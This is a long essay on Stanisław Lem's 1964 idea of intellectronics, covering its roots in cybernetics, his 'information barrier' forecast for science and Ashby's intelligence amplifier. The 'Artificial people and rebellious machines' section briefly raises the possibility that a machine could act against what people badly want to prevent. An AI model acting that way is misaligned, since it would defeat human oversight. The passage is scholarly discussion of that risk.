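# Intellectronics: Stanisław Lem's 1964 programme for machine intelligence beyond the human level

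## Lem, cybernetics and Poland before 1964

Intellectronics (in Polish *intelektronika*) is the Polish writer Stanisław Lem's name for the technology of machine intelligence, including intelligence above the human level. English readers know Lem (1921–2006) mostly for the novel *Solaris* (1961) and its film versions. He set out the idea of intellectronics mainly in a nonfiction treatise, *Summa Technologiae* (1964, in English 2013). In it he asks what technology might be able to do in the long run, and the longest chapter is about machines that think. He argues that science will eventually need more scientists than there are, and that machines more intelligent than people might help. No one would understand how these machines worked, and some of them might come to regulate society.

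Lem took most of his vocabulary for intellectronics from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded the field in the 1940s and named it in a 1948 book. The Kraków cyberneticist Andrzej Bielecki points out in a reference entry that people in the 1950s and 1960s counted artificial intelligence as part of cybernetics, though today they tend to place it in computer science. Polak and Krzanowski, in *Stanisław Lem's Visions of a Technological Future* (2022), call cybernetics the fundamental theory by which Lem interprets technology in *Summa*. Lem came across it as a medical student in Poland, at a time when the authorities disapproved of it.

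### Lem in Choynowski's seminar

Lem grew up in Lwów, now Lviv in Ukraine, where his father was a prosperous throat specialist. The family had Jewish ancestors and lived through the German occupation on false papers. In 1946 Lem and his parents, who had lost everything they owned, moved to Kraków and shared a single room. Lem studied medicine and wrote thrillers for a dime-novel weekly to earn money.

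In *Chance and Order* (1984), an autobiographical essay for *The New Yorker*, Lem recalls that he became a junior research assistant in the Konwersatorium Naukoznawcze in 1947. Mieczysław Choynowski had founded this circle for the "science of science" for assistants at the Jagiellonian University. Lem showed him a philosophical treatise and a theory of brain function that Lem had made up. Choynowski called both nonsense but took Lem on as a pupil and gave him a reading list of logic, scientific method, psychological testing and the history of science.

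Many of the books were in English, which Lem never learned to speak and could then read only with a dictionary. Choynowski had written to research institutions in the United States and Canada asking for books for Polish universities, and the parcels came through Kraków before going on to their owners. Lem could borrow whatever he liked as long as he was quick, so he read at night. In an interview quoted in Paweł Majewski's *Between an Animal and a Machine* (2018), Lem says he started with Wiener's *Cybernetics* and read it almost as Champollion read the hieroglyphs. He also borrowed Wiener's popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) and learned of the work of Claude Shannon, the American founder of information theory.

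The dates of Lem's time in the circle are slightly uncertain. Ziemian's *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanisława Lema* (2025), a set of lecture slides by a self-described amateur, puts it at 1948–1950, and the circle ended in 1950. On either dating, Lem was reading Wiener within a few years of publication. Ziemian notes that many of the early cyberneticists were physiologists, doctors or psychologists. Lem's medical training probably helped him, since the examples about nerves and muscles would have been familiar.

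### Four ideas and a machine

Wiener came to cybernetics through anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to reach its height, so the gunner has to aim where the aircraft will be. During the war, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on guns that would correct their own aim through **feedback**, in which a system measures the result of its action and uses the measurement to adjust the next action. A person does the same when adjusting a shower tap by the feel of the water. Feedback can fail when there is a delay. If the hot water takes ten seconds to arrive, the bather turns the tap too far, gets scalded, then turns it back too far and gets cold. Engineers call this swinging "hunting", and in a machine it can grow until the machine breaks. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness resembled it. He named intention tremor, in which a patient's hand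 shakes as it reaches for something. Wiener took the similarity as a sign that one theory could cover both guns and the nervous system.

Feedback of this kind is called negative because it counteracts the error, while positive feedback increases it. For example, a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker produces a howl. In the first chapter of *Summa*, Lem describes the Cold War as a system of positive feedback with only a very small negative component.

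**Homeostasis** means keeping important quantities within safe limits while the surroundings change. The human body, for example, sweats in heat and shivers in cold to keep its blood near 37°C. Lem uses the word much more broadly. He counts shells, legs, fangs and warm blood as ways in which living things hold out against their environment, and he sees technology as an artificial extension of the same tendency. In his view, people differ from most animals in that they change their surroundings to suit themselves.

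Shannon gave **information** an exact meaning: the amount of choice that a message settles. Suppose that someone has picked one of the 32 letters of the Polish alphabet and will answer only yes or no. A good question cuts the field in half, so the possibilities run from 32 to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and five questions are enough. If all the letters are equally likely, naming one of them carries five bits. In general one choice among *N* equally likely possibilities carries log₂ *N* bits. Where some outcomes are likelier than others, the average falls to

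*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin gives one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives about 0.47, since one could mostly have guessed. The formula has the same shape as the one for entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, and Lem would later describe information as entropy's reverse. Meaning does not come into it. A letter in a love poem and a letter in a tax return count alike, and Shannon complained decades afterwards that people kept expecting the theory to tell them about meaning.

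A **black box** is a device that people know only by what goes in and what comes out. For most passengers a lift is one: they press 4 and arrive at the fourth floor, and they could write down reliable rules for its behaviour without ever seeing the motor. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made this into a method in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. The investigator varies the inputs, records the outputs and looks for a rule that predicts one from the other. (Majewski, who is frank about not following the mathematics of cybernetics, says that he will leave it in a black box too.)

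Ashby also built the machine that Lem had in mind whenever he wrote of "homeostats". The homeostat of 1948 had four identical electrical units. Each had a pivoted magnet whose position set the current that the unit sent to the other three and back to itself, so a push on one magnet moved them all. The strength and direction of the connections determined whether the magnets then returned to the centre or swung to the end of their travel. Each unit had a switch with 25 positions, which Ashby had filled with random values for these connections. When a magnet moved past a fixed limit, its switch stepped to the next position. This continued until the units reached a combination of settings that kept all four magnets steady.

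The homeostat has two feedback loops. A fast one runs through the magnets, and a slow one changes the connections whenever the fast one fails. If Ashby reversed a wire, the machine lost its balance, went through other settings and usually found a new balance. He did not need to know in advance which setting would work, so the device interested people who wanted machines to do more than their makers had planned. Majewski calls it the first practical success of cybernetics, which is fair if one remembers that the machine only kept four needles steady. Blind search also scales badly. Four switches allow 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, and ten would allow about 95 trillion. If all the parts have to reach balance at once, a large homeostat built this way would never settle. Lem nevertheless used the name for any system that restores its own balance, even one that regulates a society.

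### A suspect science

Lem got into political trouble early in his career. For the monthly *Życie Nauki* ("The Life of Science") he summarised the dispute between Soviet geneticists and Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist who taught that organisms inherit acquired characteristics, and a ministry report complained of his "tendentious manner". His enthusiasm for cybernetics was also unwelcome. The *Short Dictionary of Philosophy* available to Polish readers in 1955 defined cybernetics as "a reactionary pseudoscience" aimed against materialist dialectics. Lem recalled sitting before a group of scholars in the café of the publisher Czytelnik in about 1951 while they decided whether his novel *The Magellan Nebula* could be published. They accused him of smuggling cybernetics into a book for teenagers, though he had tried to disguise it as "mechaneuristics".

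In 1954 the philosophical quarterly *Myśl Filozoficzna* published six "Dialogues on cybernetics" by Stanisław Bogusławski, Henryk Greniewski and Jerzy Szapiro. A supporter, Z., argues with a critic, K., who wants to judge the subject from a Marxist point of view. The dialogues introduce Z. as a man of good will who does not always choose the right path, and by his last line he is an "ex-follower". Still, they fill more than fifty pages, and a reader could have learned a fair amount of cybernetics from them even though the critic wins. This may have been partly intentional, since Greniewski, a Warsaw logician, became the best-known populariser of cybernetics in Poland a few years later.

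Official opinion turned in favour of cybernetics after 1956, first in the Soviet Union and then in its satellites. Lem's own book on cybernetics, *Dialogi* (*Dialogues*), came out in 1957, just before interest in the field surged. He had written its eight conversations between 1954 and 1956. Majewski thinks Lem had probably read the dialogues in *Myśl Filozoficzna* and may owe them something of the form, but none of the content. The speakers, Hylas and Philonous, take their names from George Berkeley's eighteenth-century dialogues. Hylas is eager, and Philonous corrects him.

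Lem's *Dialogues* begin with a machine that copies a living person atom by atom, which Hylas hopes will bring immortality. Philonous replies that the copy would be identical to the original but not the same person, even if the original died at the moment the copy came into being, and that nobody could say exactly what "the moment" is. In the third dialogue, Lem applies Shannon's notion of information to the growth of an embryo. An embryo becomes more ordered as it develops, which seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics, and Philonous explains why it does not. He also introduces a threshold of complexity, beyond which a system can produce other systems as complex as itself. The fourth dialogue deals with the difficulty of giving a machine human senses and movement, and with consciousness, which Lem admits he cannot define. The seventh is about the design of societies.

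The book received little attention. Majewski finds a short note, a summary and one review in the party daily *Trybuna Ludu*, whose critic thought Philonous's speeches boring and pointless. Lem later said that he had probably written the book too early, and the publication dates of other books on cybernetics support this. He explained almost nothing to beginners, who had little else to read on the subject. Greniewski's non-mathematical introduction appeared in 1959, the Polish edition of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1960, that of Ashby's *Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1961, and that of Wiener's original *Cybernetics* only in 1971.

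### The Polish school, and Lem outside it

By 1962 cybernetics was respectable enough in Poland to have its own Polish Cybernetic Society, with the economist Oskar Lange as its first chairman. That year Lange published a mathematical treatise that interpreted the Marxist laws of social development in cybernetic terms. He mainly argued that a whole can behave in ways that nobody could derive from the behaviour of its parts, and that feedback explains this without any "life force", "spirit of the nation" or invisible hand. He also argued that, under certain conditions, disturbances in such a system die away with time. Greniewski became chairman after Lange died in 1965. In a 1969 book he developed a theory of "Golems", named after the clay servant of Jewish legend, which are models that imitate human beings in at least one of four respects: imagination and dreams, mastery of language, conceptual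 thinking, and introspection. Five years earlier, Lem had been more interested in machines that would surpass people and might not resemble them at all.

Majewski respects Lange and Greniewski, who treated cybernetics as one scientific tool among others, but he is more critical of the work that followed. Marian Mazur, an engineer at the Warsaw University of Technology, built a cybernetic psychology on five "dynamic types of character", into which he sorted Horace, Caligula and Carmen. Majewski considers this ordinary talk about temperament, translated into formulae and unconnected to any data. Mazur's follower Józef Kossecki explained the partitions of Poland by the decline of the nobility, which he saw as the nation's "homeostat". Wiener had warned against such uses of cybernetics. He held that societies change too fast to supply the long, steady runs of data his statistics needed, and that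 people who study a community alter it by asking questions.

According to Majewski, Lem stood outside Polish cybernetics. Lem's works, he says, contain no references to Polish cyberneticists, or even their names; Lem had learned the subject from Wiener and Ashby in English before there was a Polish school to join. The absence of citations is better evidence of whom Lem chose to acknowledge than of whom he knew or read. Ziemian observes that Lem's relations with Polish cyberneticists after 1950 have hardly been studied, probably because scholars assume that he learned everything from English and Russian books. At least some Polish cyberneticists acknowledged Lem. Greniewski mentions *Dialogues* in his introduction of 1959, and in 1988 Piotr Sienkiewicz named Lem as the father of social cybernetics, though Majewski doubts that Lem would have welcomed that field.

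Lem's own faith in cybernetics later weakened. In a preface written in December 1971 for the second edition of *Dialogues*, he conceded that cybernetics had not united the sciences with the humanities as people had hoped, and that the computer had become an indispensable tool but not anyone's equal partner. *Summa* appeared between the two editions, when he still expected a great deal from cybernetics.

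### *Summa Technologiae*

Lem wrote *Summa Technologiae* in 1963, according to his official website, Lem.pl, and Wydawnictwo Literackie published it in Kraków the next year. The title plays on the *Summa Theologiae* of Thomas Aquinas. In an interview with Csicsery-Ronay (1986), Lem grouped the book with *Dialogues* among his discursive books, said there was "nothing fantastic about them", and admitted that he had started each without a plan. The English translation follows the 1974 edition and has eight chapters. The first edition had a ninth, on art, which Lem removed after the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski attacked it in a review.

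| Chapter | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1. Dilemmas | Why and how to write about the future |
| 2. Two Evolutions | Likenesses between biological and technical evolution |
| 3. Civilizations in the Universe | Whether intelligent life is common, and what becomes of it |
| 4. Intelectronics | Thinking machines in science and in government |
| 5. Prolegomena to Omnipotence | What people could make if present limits fell away |
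| 6. Phantomology | Artificial experience, now called virtual reality |
| 7. The Creation of Worlds | Growing knowledge without researchers; building whole worlds |
| 8. A Lampoon of Evolution | The faults of the human body as a design, and how to rebuild it |

Lem begins by limiting himself to what can be deduced from existing knowledge, "no matter how improbable their actualization". He avoids prophecy for two reasons. The first is that people rarely know what they are doing when they develop a technology. Alchemists looked for the philosopher's stone and found porcelain, and none of the discoverers of atomic energy was trying to make the destruction of life on Earth possible. The second is that change is so fast that a believable picture of the future looks laughable within a few years. Lem also doesn't assume that things will turn out well, since a civilisation able to switch stars on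 and off could also burn inhabited planets, and he writes that "the only way to deal with technology is with another technology".

Lem.pl compares *Summa* to a climbing guide to the Alps, whose author does not claim that every climber must reach every peak. The comparison is apt, and also convenient for Lem, because an unclimbed peak does not refute a guidebook. But a guidebook can be wrong about whether a peak exists or a route is passable, and *Summa*'s claims about what is possible and how to achieve it can be disputed on the same grounds.

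Intellectronics, which the translator spells "intelectronics", is the subject of the book's fourth chapter. The chapter has fifteen sections and fills 78 pages in the English edition. "A Megabyte Bomb", on the growth of science, comes near the beginning, followed by "The Intelligence Amplifier", "The Black Box", "The Morality of Homeostats" and "The Dangers of Electrocracy". The rest of Lem's chapter includes his thoughts on the beliefs that electric brains might hold. Two related proposals appear in other chapters. Imitology, a proposed science that would reproduce natural processes without first having a full theory of them, is at the end of the fifth chapter. Information farming, in which knowledge would grow by artificial evolution without a brain to work it out, is at the start of the seventh.

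## The information barrier: why science would need machine help

Lem begins his chapter on intellectronics with a forecast about science, and introduces thinking machines only as a possible remedy. The forecast covers the sections "Return to Earth", "A Megabyte Bomb" and "The Big Game" (pages 77–89 in Joanna Zylinska's translation, University of Minnesota Press, 2013). Lem considers it better founded than his previous chapter, on civilisations in space, where he had based hypotheses on other hypotheses. He argues that science has grown exponentially for three hundred years. Exponential growth never lasts long in nature, and he expects that of science to end within a lifetime.

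### Science as a channel

Shannon's theory also covers channels, such as telephone lines. A line can carry only so many bits per second, and when it is full the telephone company has to lay another. Lem describes science as the channel through which a civilisation learns about the world and about itself. Each scientist can handle only a limited amount of information, so more information requires more scientists, whom Lem compares to extra lines connected in parallel. But the new scientists also produce information, which requires still more scientists. This positive feedback can continue only while there are people left to recruit.

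Lem calls the point where science runs out of recruits the **information barrier**, or "megabyte bomb". His argument is about a shortage of people, and the limits of the brain matter because they determine how much each person can do. A popular summary, Afflictor's *Our Society Will Approach An ‘Information Barrier’*, instead describes the barrier as the point beyond which human brains can no longer interpret the deluge of information.

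Lem distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. Some questions go unasked because nobody suspects there is anything to ask, as with penicillin before its discovery. Others are known, but nobody is free to work on them. Science resembles a line of people walking into a widening space. While it can still recruit, newcomers fill the gaps, but once recruitment stops, the line gets thinner. In a note to an earlier chapter, Lem says that progress reduces the first kind of ignorance and increases the second. He admits that the number of open questions might eventually start to fall, but suggests that this could take a hundred billion years.

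Lem also imagines a sceptic, who replies that science has always neglected some things and that good planning would keep plenty of experts in the important fields. Lem answers that a civilisation must learn how to use its next source of energy before the present one runs out. If coal and oil had run out at the end of the nineteenth century, he says, people would probably not have developed nuclear technology in the middle of the twentieth, because the research needed enormous amounts of power. He expected uranium to last a few centuries at most, and nobody had yet made fusion work. He thought industry could rely on existing discoveries for about another hundred years, and he foresaw a crisis after that.

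### Lem's figures

In a note, Lem names *Science Since Babylon* (1961), by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, as his source, and his wording is close to Price's. According to Price's "law of exponential increase", quoted in *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013), each advance generates new advances at a fairly constant birth rate. Lem writes that the "births" of discoveries are proportional to the existing "population of discoveries".

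According to Lem, there were about 100,000 scientific journals, the number doubled every fifteen years, and there would be a million in 2000. These figures do not fit together. From 1964 to 2000 is 36 years, or 2.4 doublings, which gives

100,000 × 2^(36/15) ≈ 528,000.

The number of journals grows tenfold in about fifty years, so it would reach a million in 2014. The Portal Wiki's *Science Since Babylon* entry quotes Price's own version of the rule, "a power of ten in fifty years". At that rate, a million journals in 2000 would fit a count of 100,000 in 1950, and Lem may have reused a projection without updating its starting date.

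The 100,000 is doubtful as well. Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, used 30,000 living journals as an example. Garfield, in *The Significant Scientific Literature Appears In A Small Core Of Journals*, complained that even claims of 40,000 included thousands of dead ones. For 2001, Mabe (2003), in *The growth and number of journals*, estimated about 16,000 titles, and Europhysics News (2014) estimated 25,000. Definitions of a journal vary, but no reasonable one would raise these numbers to a million. Lem's argument does not depend on the exact figures, since it needs only exponential growth and a limit.

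Lem says that the number of scientists doubles every ten years and the number of discoveries every thirty. After *t* years there are 2^(t/10) times as many scientists and 2^(t/30) times as many discoveries, so discoveries per scientist change by a factor of 2^(−t/15), which means they halve every fifteen years.

| Years from start | Scientists | Discoveries | Discoveries per scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
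| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 8 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 60 | 64 | 4 | 1/16 |
| 90 | 512 | 8 | 1/64 |

The ten-year doubling matches what Price wrote about American science. Lem's thirty-year figure is harder to trace. Price says that science in America multiplies by eight while "all nonscientific things" double, and Lem may have misremembered this as a comparison within science. A reviewer of Price in The New York Review of Books gives twenty years as the doubling time for very good scientific work. At that rate, eight times as many scientists would produce 2.8 times as much good work. Output per scientist would fall to about 35% of its earlier level, a slower decline than Lem's but still a steep one.

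Lem also claims that at the current pace every inhabitant of the Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. That is far too soon. In the 1960s there were roughly a million researchers among more than three billion people, so it would take more than eleven doublings, or well over a century, even if the population stopped growing. In the sentence before, Lem mentions a calculation that the supply of people would run out at the end of the twenty-first century, which assumes that American universities train only physicists. Price allowed "another couple of centuries" for science to reach dozens of scientists per man, woman, child and dog.

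Science would run short of recruits long before it employed everybody. Doubling every ten years for fifty years would have produced about 32 million researchers, or 1% of the 1964 population, and a shortage might plausibly start at about that level. This may be the best defence of Lem's date for the bend in the growth curve, which he puts "between thirty and seventy years away", or from 1994 to 2034. He calls the bend the only part of his account that is not fiction, but he does not show how he got the dates.

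Price thought the bend had already started. In his 1965 paper he argued that growth in the leading scientific countries had been falling behind the old trend since about 1950. He expected the change from free to saturated growth to take about three doubling periods, whatever the ceiling, which meant a virtual breakdown after 30 to 45 years. He also expected developing countries to keep the world total growing at its usual rate. Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Is More Science Really Less Science?*, call Price's general forecast of a plateau "strikingly false" and attribute the continued growth largely to the spread of universities. Evidently, many more people could have become scientists than had been trained. UNESCO surveys cited by Mabe put the number of researchers at five to six million, only about one person in a thousand.

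### Does useful knowledge need more and more staff?

If the number of scientists determines the number of discoveries, Lem's figures imply that discoveries are proportional to the cube root of the number of scientists. This partly supports him, because science would need eight times the people to double its discoveries, so exponential progress would end soon after exponential recruitment did. But it also means the last people hired add very little. A civilisation that lost half its scientists would still make 79% as many discoveries, and one with a constant number of scientists would keep making discoveries at a constant rate.

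That would be a slowdown, and Lem needs to explain why it would be a crisis. He argues that technology improves by about 6% a year, that even this leaves much of humanity in need, and that the population keeps growing. This gives more reason to worry about the 1960s, when populations were growing fast, than about a society that limits its numbers, as Lem recommends in another note.

One of Lem's signs of the coming shortage also looks doubtful, because the number of physicists had grown so much. He says that Röntgen's discovery of X-rays attracted a considerable part of the world's physicists, while an equally important discovery in the 1960s would attract a fraction of a percent. If their number had doubled every ten years since 1895, half a percent of them in 1964 would be as many people as 60% in Röntgen's time.

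Price's 1965 paper contains stronger evidence against proportional staffing. He found that about half of all scientific papers come from roughly the square root of the number of authors. In a country with a million publishing scientists, a thousand of them would write half the literature and probably 70–80% of what was important in it. The country would still need the others, because they teach, check results and make measurements that the thousand rely on, and because nobody can tell at the start of a career who will be among the thousand. But a shortage of scientists would do much less damage if the most productive ones stayed.

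A field can also stop growing exponentially without dying. In an earlier study of mathematical papers, Price found that the literature of one specialised field grew exponentially from about 1760 to 1880, and that such fields later settle into linear growth.

Every new publication adds to the work of looking after scientific results. In 1944 the American librarian Fremont Rider projected that Yale's library would hold about 200 million volumes in 2040, with 12 million more arriving each year and over six thousand people needed to catalogue them. Lem worries about this in a long note to his seventh chapter. He says that if repeating an experiment becomes cheaper than finding its report, research itself is in doubt, and humanity might turn into "busy librarians". A machine could help only if it understood what it was sorting, and it would then have to be a better specialist than all the researchers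 together. I think this is his best argument for machine help, since it would hold even if there were plenty of scientists.

### The lottery

Once there are too few scientists to study everything, somebody has to decide what to leave out. Lem thinks any such decision may go badly wrong, because nobody knows in advance which research will be useful. He compares science to a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes. Someone who buys all the tickets wins all the prizes, but someone who buys half the tickets might win nothing.

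This is possible, but if the prizes are spread at random, the chance of winning nothing is less than one in 10³⁰⁰. Half the tickets will win about 500 prizes, nearly always between 450 and 550. A society that tossed coins to choose which half of its research to pursue would lose about half of its discoveries and could rely on making the rest.

The danger is greater if the prizes are clustered, so that one neglected field holds hundreds of them, or if the society needs one particular prize. Someone who needs one particular ticket and buys half of all the tickets has only an even chance of getting it. Lem's example of the next energy source involves a need for one particular discovery, and it supports his case better than the lottery does.

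It is also doubtful that the choice is blind. Price held a similar view to Lem's, and The Portal Wiki quotes him as saying that happy accidents are the strongest argument against planning research. Lem's examples are penicillin and X-rays, which people remember partly because they were accidents. Lem complains that rocketry and atomic physics were taking too many experts, but governments had put the experts there expecting results, and got them. He also says that new knowledge very rarely comes from technology already in use, though thermodynamics owed a good deal to the steam engine. Scientists can often guess reasonably well where the next result will come from. They are much worse at guessing what will matter in fifty years, which is the only kind of ignorance Lem's argument depends on.

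### Win, draw or loss

Price advised accepting that science's growth would slow. He thought it wrong to sacrifice everything else so that science could double once or twice more. Lem looks for a way out of the crisis, which he treats as a stage in a game of strategy between Civilisation and Nature. He describes three outcomes and says there may be others.

A civilisation **loses** if it has to give up studying everything and concentrate on a few subjects. Those subjects then run short of people too, so their number keeps falling. Lem grants that the sciences depend on one another, so neglecting physics also harms chemistry and medicine, but he does not think this rules the outcome out. He calls it "speciation" because civilisations would grow apart like biological species, depending on which subjects they had kept. One might survive disturbances of its star but not an epidemic. Early decisions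 would become harder to reverse, and the society might have to restrict births or people's choice of profession. Lem expects rises and falls over hundreds of years rather than a sudden collapse, but he counts even that as a defeat because nobody could foresee the consequences of each choice.

In a **draw**, the civilisation seals itself off. Lem calls this "encystment", after the protective cysts that some microbes form. People would build "a world within a world" and live on a different kind of information that they produced themselves, instead of trying to keep up with information from outside. An observer in space would not see them, which would also help to explain why astronomers find no signs of other civilisations. Lem insists that, unlike perpetual motion, this breaks no law of nature. But his sealed civilisation already has enough energy for millions of years, so it must have solved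 the problem that made the information barrier dangerous.

To **win**, a civilisation must be able to create channels of any capacity it needs. Lem rejects the obvious method, building artificial scientists, because he wants a lasting solution. More researchers, even electronic ones, would continue the old strategy of adding channels alongside the existing ones, and their number cannot increase for ever. If the demand for researchers doubles every ten years, machines that multiplied the research staff by a thousand would meet it for about a century, and machines that multiplied it by a million would meet it for about two.

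Lem counts two routes as a real win. One is to build ever more powerful intelligence amplifiers, machines that would soon surpass human scientists. These would increase the capacity of each channel, whereas an army of artificial scientists would only add more channels. The other is information farming, which would work without brains, much as evolution accumulates information in genes.

Lem is not quite consistent about the amplifier and the farm. He first presents both as forms of victory, then says that only the farm could actually break through the barrier, though he admits that it is highly hypothetical. If the amplifier's capacity is finite, exponential growth will eventually exceed it too. In a later note he concedes that some law of nature, comparable to the limit on the speed of light, might make such machines impossible to build. He still discusses the amplifier first, because many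 cyberneticists were already discussing it.

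## Amplifying intelligence beyond the human level

Lem believed that Ashby, the builder of the homeostat, was the first to propose an intelligence amplifier as a realistic project. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) argued that people of ordinary ability could build a machine to solve problems beyond any human intellect, and that they could start at once. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier* compared the machine to a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies the driver's muscle power. Lem's note instead cites Ashby's textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, which also covers intelligence amplification, according to History of Information. Lem may not have known Ashby's paper, but it sets out the reasoning behind the proposal step by step.

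### Intelligence as selection

Ashby was mainly thinking of social and economic problems. He wrote that people had built a civilisation beyond their understanding and that it was getting out of hand. The natural response is to look for a genius, but intelligence tests had found nobody with an IQ above 200. He compared looking for a genius to breeding stronger slaves, which the Romans might have considered when they needed more strength. The steam engine eventually solved that problem. Ashby wrote that a modern workman has a thousand horsepower at his disposal, while his own muscles provide about a tenth of one. Applying the same ratio of 10,000 to an average IQ of 100 gives an IQ of a million.

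Ashby's argument for amplifying intelligence starts from the claim that intelligence selects among possible answers. Any random process will produce every answer if it runs for long enough. The equation cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1 has 13 symbols. If each can be any of 50 signs, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so 73 binary digits are enough to code the equation. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, turning left or right as they collide, produce this code more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child might doodle the equation too, but would just as readily doodle cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 2. With some mathematical training, the child stops writing the wrong versions, becoming less productive but more selective. Ashby concludes that people admire geniuses for the wrong reason, because new ideas are easy to generate and the skill lies in rejecting most of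 them.

A machine that checked a million of these strings every second would need about 300 million years to check them all.

Ashby then considers the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. Medieval engineers could have argued similarly that no machine can amplify physical power, because no system of levers and pulleys gives out more work than someone puts in. A stoker gets round this limit in two stages. He uses a little energy to lift coal into a furnace, and the coal then supplies the energy that turns the factory's wheels. Selection can also happen in two stages, as when a gardener selects a sieve and the sieve separates the stones from the soil. In Ashby's numerical example, he needs a plumber, knows only Brown and Green, and decides to call Green, which is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory,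 a selection of log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so Ashby's one bit of selection has brought about 15.6 bits.

To make this automatic, Ashby would connect the problem to a device that can come to rest only when certain conditions hold. Until then, it keeps making random changes, as the homeostat did. For an economy, he suggests conditions such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a family income of at least £500 a year. People would set the conditions, and the machine would search for a way of organising society that met them.

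### Twenty switches

The second half of the paper deals with how long the search would take. Suppose the machine has twenty switches, each either on or off, and only one combination solves the problem. If a trial reveals only whether the whole combination is right, the machine may need to try all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them, which would take about twelve days at one trial per second. If it can test each switch separately, it needs at most two trials per switch, or 40 in total, and finishes in under a minute. In general, finding the right values for *n* components with *k* possible values each takes up to *kⁿ* trials if they must be tested together, but at most *k* × *n* if they can be tested separately.

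A combination lock works the same way. A good one gives no sign until every wheel is right, but a bad one clicks as each wheel reaches its number, so a thief can open it in a minute or two.

Ashby's example has a thousand components with a hundred possible values each. The number of years needed to try every combination at one per second has nearly two thousand digits. A machine that made a million trials every microsecond would shorten that number by only twelve digits. If the machine could test each component separately, it would need only 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day even at one per second. Whether a problem can be split into parts therefore matters far more than the speed of the machine.

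The quick method assumes that each switch has a right position whatever the others are doing, and that something tells the machine when that switch is right. Many problems lie between the two extremes, with switches that affect one another within groups:

| How the twenty switches depend on one another | Most trials needed |
|---|---|
| All twenty together | 1,048,576 |
| Two independent groups of ten | 2,048 |
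| Five independent groups of four | 80 |
| Each switch independent | 40 |

Ashby thinks that social and economic systems often split into temporarily independent parts, though he admits that nobody had explored the question properly. His own example makes this look doubtful, because a change in wages can affect employment, crime and family income at once. Social and economic problems are hard largely because a policy that improves one of these may make another worse.

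Lem suggests other ways to shorten the search. One is to search in a model, as Adams and Leverrier did when they found Neptune by calculation, which saved them perhaps a lifetime at the telescope. If small changes have small effects, the machine can also sample the possibilities and move towards the better ones. Past experience helps too, by ruling out regions where a solution is unlikely. These methods are sensible, but they require some of the understanding that the machine was supposed to make unnecessary. To search in a model of an economy, for example, we need to know enough about the economy to build a model that behaves like it.

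The search also has a lower limit of 20 yes-or-no answers, because identifying one setting out of 1,048,576 takes 20 bits. Ashby notes that this is the time it takes to write the solution down in binary. A real search would fall between this limit and the full million trials, and he says that only a study of the particular problem can show where. He starts the paper by saying that building can begin "today" and ends with the much more defensible claim that the possibility "is still open".

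### Artificial people and rebellious machines

Before discussing the amplifier, Lem tries to dispel some popular ideas about thinking machines in a section called "Scientific Myths". Every science, he says, has hopes that later look like myths. Classical mechanics had Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every atom and can therefore foresee the whole future. Cybernetics has the homunculus, the artificial human being of medieval legend.

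Lem says that people will certainly be able to build an electronic brain that nobody could tell from a living one, "but no one is going to do it". He compares this to the alchemists' aim of turning mercury into gold, which a nineteenth-century scientist would have called impossible. A twentieth-century physicist knows how to do it but has no reason to, since nuclear energy is far more valuable. Lem therefore thinks that arguing over whether an artificial human is possible is a waste of time. Those who deny it believe they are defending human superiority, but that defence would make sense only if somebody wanted to replace people throughout civilisation. He thinks nobody does, though he takes it for granted that machines will replace people in particular jobs.

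For Lem, the purpose of cybernetics is to build systems of any degree of complexity. His example is the human being, which he describes as a device with eight trillion parts, built according to a formula that fits into a few thousandths of a millimetre in the head of a sperm cell. He imagines an engineer who hears this description, without being told that it refers to a human, and says such a device is impossible. Cyberneticists would like to solve design problems of this kind, but Lem does not expect the solutions to look like the original dreams, just as "we can fly, but not by flapping our arms."

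The second myth is the revolt of the machines, which Lem considers a modern version of a satanic legend. He says no intelligence amplifier "will turn into an Electronic Antichrist". He thinks both myths rest on the mistake of judging machines by human standards. A sufficiently complex machine may develop something like a personality, but it would differ from a human one as much as a human body differs from a "microfusion cell". He still expects problems and dangers, including some that nobody can yet imagine. Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, gives Lem's distrust of human-like models as one of two reasons for returning to him.

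The comparison with gold fits some uses better than others. A factory has no need of an artificial person, but someone who is lonely might want one because it resembles a human. Lem allows for this later in the chapter, where he mentions Fritz Leiber's novel *The Silver Egghead* and its brothels staffed by electronic ladies who hum Bach. His case against expecting a machine revolt is also incomplete. He gives good reasons not to expect hatred or ambition from a machine, but a machine without either could still do something that people badly want to prevent.

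### Lem's amplifier

Lem defines an intelligence amplifier by comparison with machines that amplify strength. The driver of a car or a crane controls the machine but does not supply its power, and an amplifier would do for thought what the crane does for muscle. He puts the average IQ at 100 to 110, that of extremely intelligent people at 140 to 150, and the upper limit, which people rarely reach, at 180 to 190. In his view, people differ in intelligence no more than they do in physical fitness. An industrial machine might be a hundred times as powerful as its operator, and an amplifier that multiplied intelligence by the same factor would have an IQ of 10,000. Lem says such an amplifier is as real a possibility as a machine a hundred times stronger than a person. Ashby's figure is a million because he started from a more powerful machine.

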